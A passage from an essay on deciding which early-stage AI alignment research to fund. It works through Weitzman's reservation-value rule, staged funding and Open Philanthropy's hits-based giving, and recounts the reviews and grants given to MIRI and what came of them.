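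| Would the result matter under several accounts of the problem? | Yes, if nobody has to list uses | Yes, but some would want the hardest part addressed | Yes |
| What would make the researchers stop? | Yes, if the answer needn't be a date | Yes | Yes |
| What does the next step cost? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A prediction counts most when the researchers wrote it down before the experiment and other people expected something else. If an applicant has no successful prediction yet, the funder can ask for a prediction that the project would test. The claim that one direction controls a model's refusals led to such a prediction.

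By an account of the problem, I mean a view of how AI might cause serious harm, — 

such as a model that deliberately deceives people, or one that picks up bad habits from flawed training data. Research on how models recognise tests matters under both views. This question resembles the DeepMind team's advice to explore in settings that look valuable from several perspectives. Wentworth could fairly object that a result can help a little under every account and still leave the hardest part of the problem untouched.

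Researchers asked when they would stop a project should name an observation that would make them do so. For example, they might say they will stop if their method finds as much structure in randomised networks as in trained ones. This condition doesn't need a deadline, which Ngo thinks would harm open-ended work by making researchers feel a sense of scarcity. A funder can still add a deadline if it knows roughly how long good projects take to show a signal.

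A proposal needs much less promise to justify its next step if that step is a test that takes little effort. Fischer argues that philosophers have concentrated on theories and neglected experiments, although a theory's promise depends on whether somebody can test it. A simple experiment with a clear signal therefore counts in a proposal's favour even if the theory is vague. Turner's team had only a vague theory of impact for its maze experiments, but subtracting one set of activations from another took very little effort.

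### When to try a long shot first

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman published a rule for choosing the order in which to try uncertain projects. Each project costs c to try and then reveals its payoff, X. The searcher can stop at any time and keep the best payoff found so far. Weitzman gave each project a *reservation value*, z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the project would improve on a payoff of z that the searcher already had. At the reservation value, this improvement equals the project's cost. The searcher should try the project with the highest z first, then the next highest, and stop once the best payoff so far is at least as large as every remaining z.

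Suppose two projects each take 1 unit of resources. Project A returns 10 units with probability 0.5, and project B returns 100 units with probability 0.02. Each returns nothing otherwise.

- For A, 1 = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z = 8.
- For B, 1 = 0.02 × (100 − z), so z = 50.

The rule puts B first, although its expected net gain is only 1 and A's is 4. The searcher has no reason to try A once B has succeeded, but should still try B if A succeeds first, because 100 would be a large improvement on 10.

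| Plan | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Try only B | 1 |
| Try only A | 4 |
| Try A, then B | 4.90 |
| Try B, then A if B fails | 4.92 |

The order makes very little difference here. Most of the benefit comes from trying both projects, so the example supports including a long shot more than it supports starting with one. A funder with money for only one project should choose A.

A deadline can reverse the order. If B's result arrives in time only with probability q, its reservation value becomes 100 − 50/q.

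| Chance that B arrives in time | B's reservation value | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | Try B first |
| 60% | about 17 | Try B first |
| 52% | about 4 | Try A first, and B only if A fails |
| Below 50% | Below 0 | Don't try B |

B ranks below A when q is less than about 0.54, so a funder that is slightly more pessimistic about the deadline could go from trying B first to not trying it at all.

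Weitzman's rule assumes that only the best result counts. This fits a search for one complete solution to alignment, but developers may need several imperfect safeguards that work together. If the benefits add up, A's success doesn't reduce B's value, and a funder with limited money should start with the projects that return the most per dollar. Researchers who disagree about whether safety needs one deep insight or many partial measures will therefore disagree about long shots even if they agree on the odds.

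The rule also assumes that the searcher knows those odds. If B's chance of success is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 50, its reservation value drops from 50 to 0. Nobody can reliably tell these chances apart for early-stage research, so the calculation is most useful for showing funders which of their guesses the decision depends on.

### Paying in stages

A funder can reduce its dependence on those guesses by paying for a small first step. Suppose B's first stage costs 0.2 and its second costs 0.8. One project in four passes the first stage, including every project that would eventually succeed. The expected cost then falls from 1 to

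0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4

B's expected net gain rises from 1 to 1.6, and B is worth trying as long as it has at least a 20% chance of arriving in time, down from 50%.

But the first stage has to be a good test. If it wrongly rejects half of the projects that would have succeeded, B's expected net gain falls to 0.6, and the funder would have done better to pay for the whole project at once. With these numbers, staging helps only if the test keeps more than 70% of the eventual successes. A two-week first stage would fall far short of that for work that shows nothing for two months.

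### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, said it was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. In its example, a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that is certain to prevent 500.

According to the essay, the funder doesn't require strong evidence, agreement among experts or a written case that would convince outsiders. A staff member who knows the field should be excited about the project and able to answer questions about how it could fail. The funder also considers the best and worst plausible outcomes. It tries to have few decision-makers, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to produce an extraordinary success.

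The essay's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's support for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. The essay admits that choosing such examples may hide many failures. The examples also all had a clear purpose. McCormick couldn't know whether the research would work, but she knew what she wanted from it. Her case supports accepting a high risk of failure, which is different from funding work before anyone can name a use for it.

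The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gives a stricter version of the policy in *Hits-Based Giving*. Staff try to fund only people with clear goals and legible outputs, and they turn a project down if they aren't sure what success would look like. This would exclude a lot of early-stage research if only a use counted as success, but much less if a clear answer to a question also counted.

Someone still has to check whether the hits occur. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it done. Coefficient Giving says its staff now forecast the chances of success and track those forecasts. If a funder expects one grant in ten to be a hit, the chance of getting no hits in 30 grants is about 4%. Getting none would be good reason to doubt the forecasts if the grants had had enough time to succeed.

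### Betting on neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy that uses its profits to pay for research, looks for alignment ideas that few others are working on. It began with devices that connect brains to computers, then moved into AI safety as it came to expect powerful AI sooner. It published a list of ten neglected ideas, called them first guesses, and planned small prizes for better suggestions. One idea was to study how the brain produces empathy and build similar mechanisms into AI systems.

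An unlikely approach can be the better choice if the likely one is crowded. Suppose a popular approach has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is, each team has an independent 20% chance of finding the solution. With ten teams already at work, an eleventh raises the overall chance of success by

0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2 ≈ 1.1%

The first team on an approach with a 10% chance of being workable adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, nearly twice as much. But if that approach has less than about a 5% chance, the eleventh team on the popular one adds more. Other funders may have ignored an idea because they looked at it carefully and found it hopeless. In its essay, Open Philanthropy warns that a funder who understands a field only superficially will tend to collect such projects.

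### The review of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, turned to full-time technical safety research in 2013. In its main programme, Agent Foundations, researchers tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. They hoped that people who understood the basics of reasoning would make fewer dangerous mistakes when designing an AI system, though they didn't expect to build one from this mathematics.

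One of the problems was how to be uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The digits of π are fixed, so such a reasoner would give a distant digit either a 0% or a 100% chance of being 5. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated that digit should give it about a 10% chance, and MIRI wanted a general theory of how to assign such probabilities.

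In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views.

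Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on automated theorem proving. The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

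MIRI had expected unenthusiastic reviews. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes predictions that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had sent before the reviews. For one paper on mathematical uncertainty, Soares gave a 20% chance that an external reviewer would call it good, 60% "meh" and 20% bad. Soares thought neither of the two main papers was compelling alone. Soares found them interesting because the simplest methods for solving their problems didn't fit together, and trying to combine them had led to a better result, logical induction.

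MIRI also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose a funder starts with a 30% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and expects an unimpressed review 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. An unimpressed review then lowers the funder's estimate only to about 28%, while an enthusiastic one raises it to about 46%. But an applicant who discounts bad reviews in advance should say what evidence would count against the work.

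Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its assessment, valued having people in the field who thought differently, and credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that after two years it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

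### The larger grants and what followed

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI at a much larger size, $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views, but it now had a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

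One enthusiastic reviewer can be good evidence that work is valuable, especially if that reviewer has a strong record and understands the work. But a funder who keeps asking reviewers is likely to find an enthusiast even for work of little value. If each of 12 reviewers had an independent 10% chance of being enthusiastic about such work, the chance of at least one enthusiastic review would be about 72%. Dewey wrote in 2017 that there was about a 10% chance that MIRI's kind of research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI. Dewey thought that was enough to justify some support, and that MIRI was already about the right size.

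In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, and a committee set the amount. Both grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them as it thought best. By 2019 MIRI had shifted much of its effort to a different programme, which it had started in 2017 and kept mostly private.

MIRI had looked for a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this programme had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time it thought was left.

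The failure is better evidence about the later grants than about whether the 2016 reviewers were right, because they had reviewed Agent Foundations, and MIRI continued to publish related work. Open Philanthropy had based its renewal partly on a result anyone could examine, but some of the money probably went to research that outsiders could not examine. A funder that gives researchers this much freedom could ask them to explain, in confidence, any major change of direction, while leaving them free to make it.

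MIRI answered the question of what would make it stop when it ended its main effort on the programme after about three years and said so publicly. Some staff still hoped to rescue the programme. In 2024 MIRI announced a larger change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and its top priority was now to persuade the public and governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.
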